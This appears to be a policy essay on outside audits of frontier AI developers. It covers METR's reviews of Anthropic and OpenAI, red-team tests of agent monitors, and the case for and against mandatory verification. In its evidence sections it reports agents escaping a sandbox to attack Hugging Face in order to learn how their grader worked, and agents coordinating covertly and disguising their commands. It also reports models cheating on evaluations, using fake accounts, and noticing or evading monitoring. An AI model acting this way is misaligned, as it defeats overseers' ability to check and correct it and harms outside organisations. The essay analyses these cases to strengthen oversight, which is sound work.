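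METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's main index of test scores, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

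For an audit of the development process, the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts matters more than the exact speedup. Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

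METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another section of the same August report with far less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic again held a veto and made no redactions. The two reviews covered different subjects, so differences between them can't be attributed to access alone. Still, the team inside Anthropic could check the report against the underlying data, while reviewers who have only the report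 can test little beyond its logic.

Reviewers who got deeper access also faced heavier redaction. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the acceleration study, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers progress faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Audits normally keep some evidence from the public, since an auditor's job is to read what others may not, but it is less normal for the audited company to decide alone what the auditor may publish.

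Anthropic also limited the investigation itself. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figures would have allowed outsiders to compare the company's use of computing power with its stated priorities. A financial auditor who lost access to a comparable account would normally have to explain how the loss affected the audit opinion.

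The terms have since become somewhat better for the reviewer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. It also named SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The first reports published under these terms should show how narrow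 the categories are in practice.

### Attacking a company's safeguards from inside

Reviewers have also tested internal safeguards directly. OpenAI has a system that monitors the AI agents its staff use, to catch agents that act against their instructions. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat it. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and METR published the results on 22 October 2026. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs. In March, METR had reported similar weaknesses after one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

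Of all the work described here, this comes closest to testing a control as an auditor would. The weakness was in a working part of the company's process and would exist whichever model the agents ran on. In three weeks, two people found faults that OpenAI's staff had missed, which suggests that such tests can reveal a lot for the effort they take.

### Checking a company against its own framework

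None of these projects was meant to check whether a company had followed its own safety framework as a whole. Homewood and colleagues call such a check a third-party compliance review. They expect these reviews to make companies more likely to keep their commitments and to give boards, staff and outsiders reason to believe they have. They weigh these benefits against the risk of leaks, the cost, and the damage to a company's reputation if the review finds a breach. They think methods from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

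A company commissioning a compliance review must decide who does the work, what they may see, how they judge compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each decision, Homewood and colleagues set out a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. Because the choices are partly independent, readers learn very little from hearing only that a company had a compliance review. The company might have shown the reviewer its test logs and board minutes but announced only that a review had occurred, or it might have published a detailed report based on little more than organisation charts.

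A compliance review would begin with a judgement like METR's about Anthropic's early warning threshold, because whether a model has crossed a threshold can determine which of a framework's rules apply. The reviewer would then find out who at Anthropic decided that the models were still below the threshold, which figures they had, and whether the framework required any action that the company did not take.

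### How the companies see outside assessment

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, set out its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments*. The companies hold that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work and corporate governance. They argue that internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders contribute independence, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective.

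The Forum says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Only the first involves reviewing what the company did, and it can take several forms. An assessor might repeat a test, concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. This often reveals coding errors, biased scoring or a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. An assessor might instead examine a test's design, for example to see whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. This can improve a test before anyone runs it, but cannot catch mistakes made in running it. In a third form, which the Forum calls holistic review, the assessor follows the reasoning from test results to the decision to deploy a model. METR's work on the February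 risk report combined design review with holistic review.

The claim that outsiders cannot replace internal teams is reasonable, and supporters of audits don't dispute it, since an auditor needs internal work to examine. The main disagreement is about control. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the company. The Forum's report also excludes wider AI auditing and checks of legal compliance, so it describes how companies use outside help without arguing for or against letting anyone else require it.

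### AVERI and the missing standards

The Forum acknowledged that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, aims to address these problems. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, cofounded it in 2025. He launched it publicly on 15 January 2026, together with the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage says that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules."

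AVERI is a think tank and does not intend to become a commercial auditor. It wants to make audits of frontier developers effective and universal by developing standards, building tools and persuading insurers, investors, large customers and governments to ask for audits. It also planned a few pilot audits with companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, the institute's founder, describes the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, as an early "bronze standard" and calls for a more detailed "gold standard" that auditors could act on. The gold standard would specify, for instance, when a company must show an auditor its training process and whether the auditor should work on a company laptop.

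At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with a commercial interest in audits, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the money.

### Measured against a full process audit

The largest gap is in scope. METR has examined particular arguments, one question about the speed of progress, and parts of two companies' monitoring. None of these projects followed a single model from its training data to the meeting that approved its release. An auditor would need version records and test logs to settle the example claim in the previous section, but for the February review METR received mostly documents, answers and summaries that Anthropic had prepared.

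The reviewers also lacked agreed criteria. METR judged the February report on the quality of its evidence and reasoning, using its own categories of minor, significant and critical issues. These categories are sensible, but another reviewer could have defined them differently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make structured, standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. This objection has force for predictions about what a model might do, but much less for facts about past events, such as how many employees answered a survey question.

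Outside reviewers' authority is weaker still. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has over it. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings suggests that it does not simply serve Anthropic. But the abandoned check on computing power supports the point about authority, and METR itself noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

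The autumn assessment at Anthropic drew on internal data, interviews and a long stay on site, and in some respects it went further than AAL-1, the best level that existed in January 2026. But it covered only one question at one company, and its terms let the company withdraw part of the work. There has also been little follow-up. The two versions of METR's February review recorded changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and when METR's findings on OpenAI appeared, there was only OpenAI's word for the repairs to its monitoring.

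## The argument for requiring independent verification

The reviewers described so far went where companies invited them. A legal duty to admit an auditor needs more justification than an invitation does, and the argument for one has five premises:

1. Some risks arise during development, and nobody can see them in the finished product.
2. Developers' own reports are not reliable enough to settle whether those risks are under control.
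3. A competent outsider with access can find out more.
4. What the outsider finds changes what developers do or what other people decide.
5. Voluntary audits will not reach the developers that most need them.

A company could accept every premise on this list except the last and still oppose a law, since voluntary audits would then be enough. The premises also depend on each other. For example, auditors' access matters little if developers ignore what they find.

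### Some risks do not show in the finished product

Product tests rely on a model behaving in the test as it would in ordinary use, which is harder to assume when the model suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The figure is from a wider study of how well people can still monitor AI systems, summarised in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote outright that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

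Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of the test runs, so testers can't easily tell whether this affected its behaviour. They would want to compare these runs with runs in which it did not consider a test, but those make up only 4% of the total. The model may have behaved well regardless. Considering a possibility is different from believing it, and a model that believes it is being tested may still act as it always does. If Mythos 5.2 wonders about tests just as often during ordinary work, the test runs could even be a fair sample of its behaviour. But because testers can't easily tell, good conduct in such a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere than it looks. Bad conduct is ambiguous too, because a model might do things in what it takes for a simulation that it would not do otherwise.

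A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in tests of ability. If the model solves a hard problem, it has the ability to do so whatever it suspected, though a low score might mean that it held back. A high score can still be misleading, because the model may have exploited a flaw in the test instead of completing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

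Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, which used fake identities in AISI's test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. A process auditor could check what Anthropic changed in training between the models and read logs of the newer ones doing ordinary work for the company's staff. This evidence might not settle the question, but auditors could gather it without disguising a test.

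But test awareness also affects the developer's own tests, which are much of what a process auditor reads. Even if an auditor confirms that staff followed the rules and ran every test on the right version, the results may still be misleading. The 96% figure is a reason to examine training records, incident reports and logs of real use, but not to trust the developer's scores more than an outsider's.

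The premise is easier to defend for models that never become products. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through hacking exercises escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. METR had tested one of the other models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its launch, but a pre-launch test would not have covered the prototype. An auditor of the development process could have asked what connections the prototype had to the outside world.

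### Developers' own reports leave gaps

A developer that assesses its own model has reasons to find it safe. Brundage and colleagues point to commercial pressure and to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress their own doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. A motive to mislead is not proof that developers have misled anyone, so their record matters more.

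The widest survey of that record, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023 and 2024. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators, judged on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

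A zero meant that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its word. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues accept that some may have complied without showing it. Companies have a good reason to keep details of how they protect model weights secret, since publishing them would help a thief. A confidential auditor would be most useful here, because the auditor could inspect the security and publish only a conclusion.

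A more specific accusation came in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI has not published risk assessments it committed to publishing, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. Even if the allegation is correct, OpenAI's staff may have completed the assessments and kept them private, or may never have done them. The public cannot tell which, but an auditor could ask for the files.

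Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it first. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found the leading companies have "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". A company may have good reasons to revise a rule, such as a test that no longer measures anything useful. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework would pass a company that had loosened the framework the week before.

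The developers' best answer is that they do report bad news. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings and invited METR to investigate. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) credit both companies for this, but argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. They overstate the point in the OpenAI case, since by their own account Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. They are also campaigning for a bill in Congress that would license independent verifiers.

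Anthropic's case better supports requiring independent verification. In the instructions for a set of tests, the company told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the test machines were connected to the internet. The first break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. In one case the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. However honest its staff were, Anthropic could not have reported the break-ins in May because it did not yet know about them. An auditor who compared the instructions with the machines' network settings would have seen the contradiction, but only if the audit covered the outside contractor that ran the tests.

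METR's reviews of Anthropic also found a missing survey answer and a public report that understated the company's acceleration. These cases involve vague promises, omissions and, at Anthropic, a serious failure that nobody had spotted. None shows a developer inventing a safety result, so they are weaker evidence than the accounting frauds that people often mention in this debate. They are still enough to make self-reporting an unsafe basis for high-stakes decisions.

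### An outsider with access can find out more

The OpenAI incident also gives the best recent example of what outsiders can do. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Before the report, people believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

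The investigators also found that the agents were looking for a way to trick the program that marked their work, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program operated. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have found alone. Its own investigation was still under way, and its report drew partly on METR's work. OpenAI also chose the period under review and excluded earlier incidents in training, its investigation process and its planned repairs from the review. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. On publication day, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

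The timetable is more informative than the headline numbers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back for two more days after METR questioned in its first report how the company had put the data together. METR complained in a second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts during a third visit. There the team learned that a recurring term in the messages, which it had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. The team would have published that mistake if the review had ended after the first visit.

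The Frontier Model Forum objects that internal teams know their systems best. This is true but does not contradict the premise, because an outsider can add something without knowing more overall. A harder problem is that an audit may be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues point out that somebody could switch off a safety feature, or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave almost no trace for an auditor to find.

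AI systems are adding to this problem. At OpenAI, some agents learned to disguise the commands they ran, and METR found small-scale disguises of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Auditors now have to consider whether logs have been altered by the software under audit, as well as by employees. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. As models become able to do more without writing it down, auditors can learn less from their transcripts.

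The quantity of records is another obstacle. METR's team had six days and over a thousand very long transcripts, more than it could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Access can help outsiders find out more, but how much more depends on their time and tools.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 80 out of 100 developers comply with their safety frameworks. A reader who knows nothing else about any of them should be 80% confident that a given developer complies. Suppose also that auditors never wrongly accuse a compliant developer.

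An auditor who catches 90% of violators exposes 18 of the 20 and wrongly clears two. That leaves 82 developers with clean reports, 80 of whom deserve them, so the reader's confidence in a developer with a clean report rises to 80/82, or about 98%. An auditor who catches only 30% of violators exposes six and wrongly clears 14, so confidence rises only to 80/94, or about 85%. The two auditors' clean reports may look identical, but the second auditor's adds only about five percentage points to the 80% confidence the reader started with.

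If *p* is the reader's confidence before the audit and *d* is the share of violators that the auditor catches, the reader's confidence after a clean report is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)). A reader who begins at 50% ends at about 91% after the stronger audit and 59% after the weaker one, so the quality of the audit matters more to this reader than to one who begins at 80%.

Real auditors also raise false alarms. If the stronger auditor wrongly faults 10% of compliant developers, a developer with a clean report still has about a 97% chance of being compliant. But eight of the 26 developers that now receive bad reports have done nothing wrong, so an accused developer would have a fair claim to an appeal.

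These detection rates are invented for the example. A real audit would have different rates for different kinds of breach, because an auditor might catch nine out of ten careless releases and hardly any hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research into audit quality, including whether two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Someone could also plant known breaches in a set of records and count how many the auditor finds. Until someone measures detection rates, readers of a clean report have to guess them, though they matter most in judging what the report shows.

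### Findings have to change a decision

A hospital that buys only from developers it is at least 95% sure about would start buying after the stronger audit above but not after the weaker one. An audit that cannot change anyone's decision wastes money. Avin and colleagues similarly wrote in 2021 that audits contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

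There is some evidence that developers respond to what others find. Government testers have reported faults that developers corrected before release, and OpenAI says it patched the holes that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. The July incidents involved no auditor, but they show that news of one company's failure can lead another to look for its own. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found break-ins up to three months old.

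Auditors who work with several companies could spread news of incidents faster. A company that sees only its own incidents may mistake a common fault for an isolated one. METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, and The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that developers might invest in safeguards earlier if they expect an outside review. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements from AI companies to support it.

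There is even less evidence about how audits affect other people's decisions. In theory, a bank or government agency could rely on one shared audit instead of examining every model itself. If something went wrong, the bank could use the audit to show a court that it had taken reasonable care. Insurers could charge less for businesses that use audited models, an idea already included in a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the people who worked on Brundage's paper. These predictions are sensible, but most buyers and insurers do not yet have frontier audits to rely on.

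An obvious objection is that a developer can ignore an unwelcome report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it had no power to make Anthropic act on that view. A law could require developers to act on audits, for example by answering each finding within a fixed time or delaying a release. A law that required only the audit would leave developers as free to ignore the findings as they are now.

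### Voluntary audits may miss the developers that need them most

If buyers care about safety, audits might spread without any law. Careful developers would publish clean reports, and buyers would begin to distrust developers that had none, which would push the rest to submit to audits too. Economists call this unravelling. Something like it has worked for consumer goods, where manufacturers choose to pay testing companies such as UL because buyers avoid products without independent testing.

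Recent events give this view some support. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Neely (2026) calls Anthropic's arrangement a large step but notes that the company still decides which material falls into the categories it may redact.

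Unravelling only works if silence looks bad, and for now it doesn't look very bad. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 developers comply. If 40 of those volunteer for an audit and no violator does, 60 developers remain silent, and 40 of them comply. A buyer's confidence that a silent developer complies falls from 80% to 67%, so the developer may not lose many sales. Any silent developer can also plausibly say it is protecting trade secrets.

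Some developers have few customers to lose. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing a product. They also describe adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for real safety work, careless ones can make the same claims for less, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay extra.

The White House scores partly fit this pattern. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. Voluntary effort seems to concentrate among companies that already cooperate with each other and with outsiders. But some of the low scorers hardly develop models themselves, so Wang and colleagues' results do not show that careless frontier developers are staying away.

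Another weakness of voluntary audits, even at willing companies, is that reviewers who depend on future invitations have a reason to be gentle. In a footnote to its OpenAI investigation, METR says it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. A legal right of entry would remove that reason to be gentle, but would not settle who picks and pays the auditor.

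Even without a general mandate, governments could put pressure on developers by buying AI only from those that have been audited, starting with health and defence. This would create steady demand for audits, and governments could learn from the first results, but it would affect only companies that want government contracts. Insurers are likely to concentrate on everyday losses from using AI, such as a faulty answer that costs a customer money, because they have little basis for pricing a catastrophe that begins inside a laboratory.

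Reputation is also an uneven incentive. After contaminated milk poisoned children in China in 2008, buyers lost trust in producers across the industry, and Brundage and colleagues expect a major AI accident to have a similar effect. A careless developer would therefore bear only part of the reputational damage it caused, which gives careful companies a selfish reason to want their rivals audited.

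Courts and consumer regulators can punish false safety claims. Eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, particularly for children. The courts have not yet tested those allegations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Brinsa. The threat of a lawsuit should make developers more careful about what they promise, but it might also lead them to promise less. Lawsuits also usually come only after somebody discovers that a statement was false.

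Experience in other industries suggests that verification tends to become mandatory after people have died. The United States required approval of new drugs only after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders supported the 1926 federal law that introduced some certification, because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

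Even so, Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular mandate. They see direct requirements as a hedge in case markets prove too weak, but warn that a law could burden developers without improving safety much. Existing rules mostly oblige companies to have a safety policy and specify little about its content, so a compulsory auditor might have few demanding criteria to apply. If a law required more audits than competent people could carry out, auditors would be tempted to cut corners, and the 30% case above would become more likely than the 90% one. A compelled company might also hand over only what the law requires, whereas OpenAI twice invited METR back and gave it more data.

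Mandatory verification is also limited by geography. Brundage and colleagues single out China as a country that produces many frontier systems but has relatively little independent assessment. An American or European law could apply to a Chinese developer that sells its models in those markets, but would have little power over one that does not.

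## The argument against: cost, secrecy and false assurance

Critics can expect compulsory audits to do more harm than good even if they accept that developers' own reports leave gaps. Audits take money and staff time, they give outsiders access to valuable secrets, and a poor audit may persuade people to trust a developer they should be wary of. Few of these objections rest on experience with frontier developers, because no outside review of one has yet covered the whole development process. Much of the evidence comes instead from audit laws for hiring software and social media.

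### No agreed standards

An audit needs criteria, and people who work on AI have agreed on few. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Two competent auditors could apply different criteria to the same developer and reach opposite conclusions, and readers would have no good way to choose between them.

A law can require audits without setting out how to conduct them. New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software specifies what an audit must report. But according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules leave the auditor to work out how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

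One response is to ask auditors narrower questions. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records a suggestion that if auditors are liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, their questions should be as close as possible to yes or no. For example, an auditor could check whether staff finished every listed test before managers approved the launch. Judging whether the company chose a sensible danger threshold requires an auditor to weigh several factors. In such cases, NTIA considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and method so that readers can compare audits.

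The lack of standards is therefore a good argument against a law requiring auditors to certify models as safe, but a poor one against a law requiring them to check whether a developer followed its own published rules. However, a developer with lax rules would pass that check easily.

Waiting for standards also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation methods and practice to develop alongside longer-term standards. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that regulation usually arrives after much of the damage, as it did for social media. It proposes that independent certification could give buyers and investors a reliable signal earlier, while regulation is still incomplete.

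However, their proposal has its own standards problem. They want certificates to rest on evidence of good real-world outcomes, but accept that established evaluation methods cannot yet provide it. Such evidence is especially hard to get for catastrophic risks. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, 98% of years will pass without one, so a year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Early certification looks more feasible for narrower claims, such as whether a company protects its model weights as promised.

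### Paperwork in place of safety work

Assembling records for an auditor takes safety researchers away from their research. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a critique of Korea's AI Basic Act by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues against this kind of burden. The Act requires companies to assess, document and report the risks of high-impact AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. ITIF regards much of this as box-ticking. It wants ministries to set measurable targets instead, and a public institute to design tests of whether systems meet them.

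ITIF was criticizing duties that companies carry out themselves, but its argument also applies to outside audits, because auditors need records too. ITIF wrote before the Act took effect in January 2026, so it had no figures on the hours lost.

Measuring results works when results are frequent and easy to count. A ministry could measure how often a loan system wrongly rejects applicants, for example. It would struggle to measure risks that do not show in the finished product. Development records are a large part of the evidence for those risks.

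Careful developers also need many of these records themselves. A company that cannot say which version of a model it tested has a safety problem whether or not it is audited. The objection is stronger when an auditor wants the same facts in a new format, or when a law measures compliance by the number of documents, regardless of how staff used them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that companies may aim only for the legal minimum.

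### Cost and delay

Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their least demanding audit, AAL-1, at $300,000 to $600,000. The upper figure is 0.06% of a $1 billion training budget. At the same price, an audit would take 10% to 20% of a start-up's $3 million annual budget. A small firm's audit would probably be cheaper because there is less to examine, but the cost objection is clearly much stronger for small firms than for frontier developers.

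Research on certification in other industries supports the worry about small firms. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues adopted certification more substantively because they could afford to meet the criteria. Burdensome assessments may also deter firms that would pass. Cihon and colleagues report that mandatory programmes achieve higher compliance, although some studies find voluntary ones more cost-effective.

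The think tank interface replies that exempting the big developers would hurt small firms. Many European start-ups build products on models from a few large companies, which dictate the terms. A ten-person start-up cannot demand certificates from these companies the way a car manufacturer can from its suppliers, and it takes on legal and reputational risks from a model it cannot check. One audit of the model's developer could serve all these customers, at a cost that interface calls minimal for companies spending millions or billions on training.

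A law therefore has to place the duty to get an audit on a company that can afford one and has the evidence. Local Law 144 places it on employers, most of whom lease their hiring software. Neither the employer nor its auditor normally has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings.

How much audits delay releases depends on whether the law requires developers to wait for the auditor. A yearly audit of a company's practices need not delay any release, but a four-week audit before each release would delay them all, including the release of a model that fixes a fault in the previous one. Lawmakers could limit the delays by requiring a prior audit only for the few releases that substantially increase a model's capabilities.

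### Leaks of weights and trade secrets

A developer cannot get stolen model weights back, and every auditor with access adds another person and another computer that a thief could target. ITIF raises a related concern about the Korean government's power to demand data and inspect companies. It asks for limits on inspection rather than abolition. It wants officials to request only what they strictly need to verify compliance, leave unrelated business data alone and protect what they receive.

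The secure methods described earlier reduce the risk but don't remove it. A law can also give auditors access to information without requiring all of it to be published. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors of large online platforms access to all relevant data, but allows redactions in the public reports. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticizes the auditors for looking at too little. None of the paper's five main criticisms concerns a leak. This is only modest reassurance for AI developers, because a leak of a frontier model's weights would generally be more dangerous than a leak of a platform's records.

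Companies may also want to hide evidence of their own faults. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a firm which documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them. If the firm records a risk and doesn't address it, the record may hurt the firm more in court than ignorance would have, which gives companies a reason not to look for risks. Lawmakers could protect audit findings from use in lawsuits, but protection that is too broad would also protect a developer that finds a danger and does nothing.

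### Rules that freeze immature practice

Methods for testing AI change faster than laws do. ITIF criticises the Korean Act for deciding which systems need safety measures by how much computing power was used to train them, because computing power does not reliably predict risk. Even if the criterion is wrong, it applies until the law changes.

Audit criteria can go out of date in the same way. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. When a better dataset appears, the rule keeps developers using the worse one. They recommend that certification rely mainly on governance criteria of lasting value, and that certifiers update the technical criteria as methods improve.

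For a frontier developer, a general rule such as "record which version you tested" should remain useful for years, but one as specific as "score below 80% on these 200 biology questions" may be useless after the next model. However, general rules bring back the problem of vague criteria, because someone must decide what they require in a particular case. One compromise is for the law to state the duty and a public body to revise the methods every year. This works only if that body has enough expertise and auditors don't simply adopt the company's own interpretation.

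### Certificates that do not make anything safer

The most serious objection is that an audit may reassure people without reducing the danger. Management researchers call this decoupling, and Cihon and colleagues distinguish two forms. In symbol-substance decoupling, a certificate describes a company inaccurately, for example by stating that staff tested the final version of a model when they had tested an earlier one. In means-ends decoupling, the company does everything the certificate requires, but this doesn't achieve the certificate's purpose. Staff might test the right version, but with questions that do not measure the danger.

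To keep certificates accurate, Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by qualified outsiders who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. These measures don't help if the criteria are wrong. Narrow criteria can also move a problem elsewhere, which researchers call the waterbed effect. For instance, if auditors examined only models that customers can use, a developer might keep its riskiest work on internal models.

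Decoupling can leave people worse off than having no audit, because a bank that would have tested a model itself may rely on the certificate instead. Two audit laws already in force give some idea of how often this happens and why.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check each tool every year for bias by race and sex, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

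The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 makes employers report their ratios but sets no minimum.

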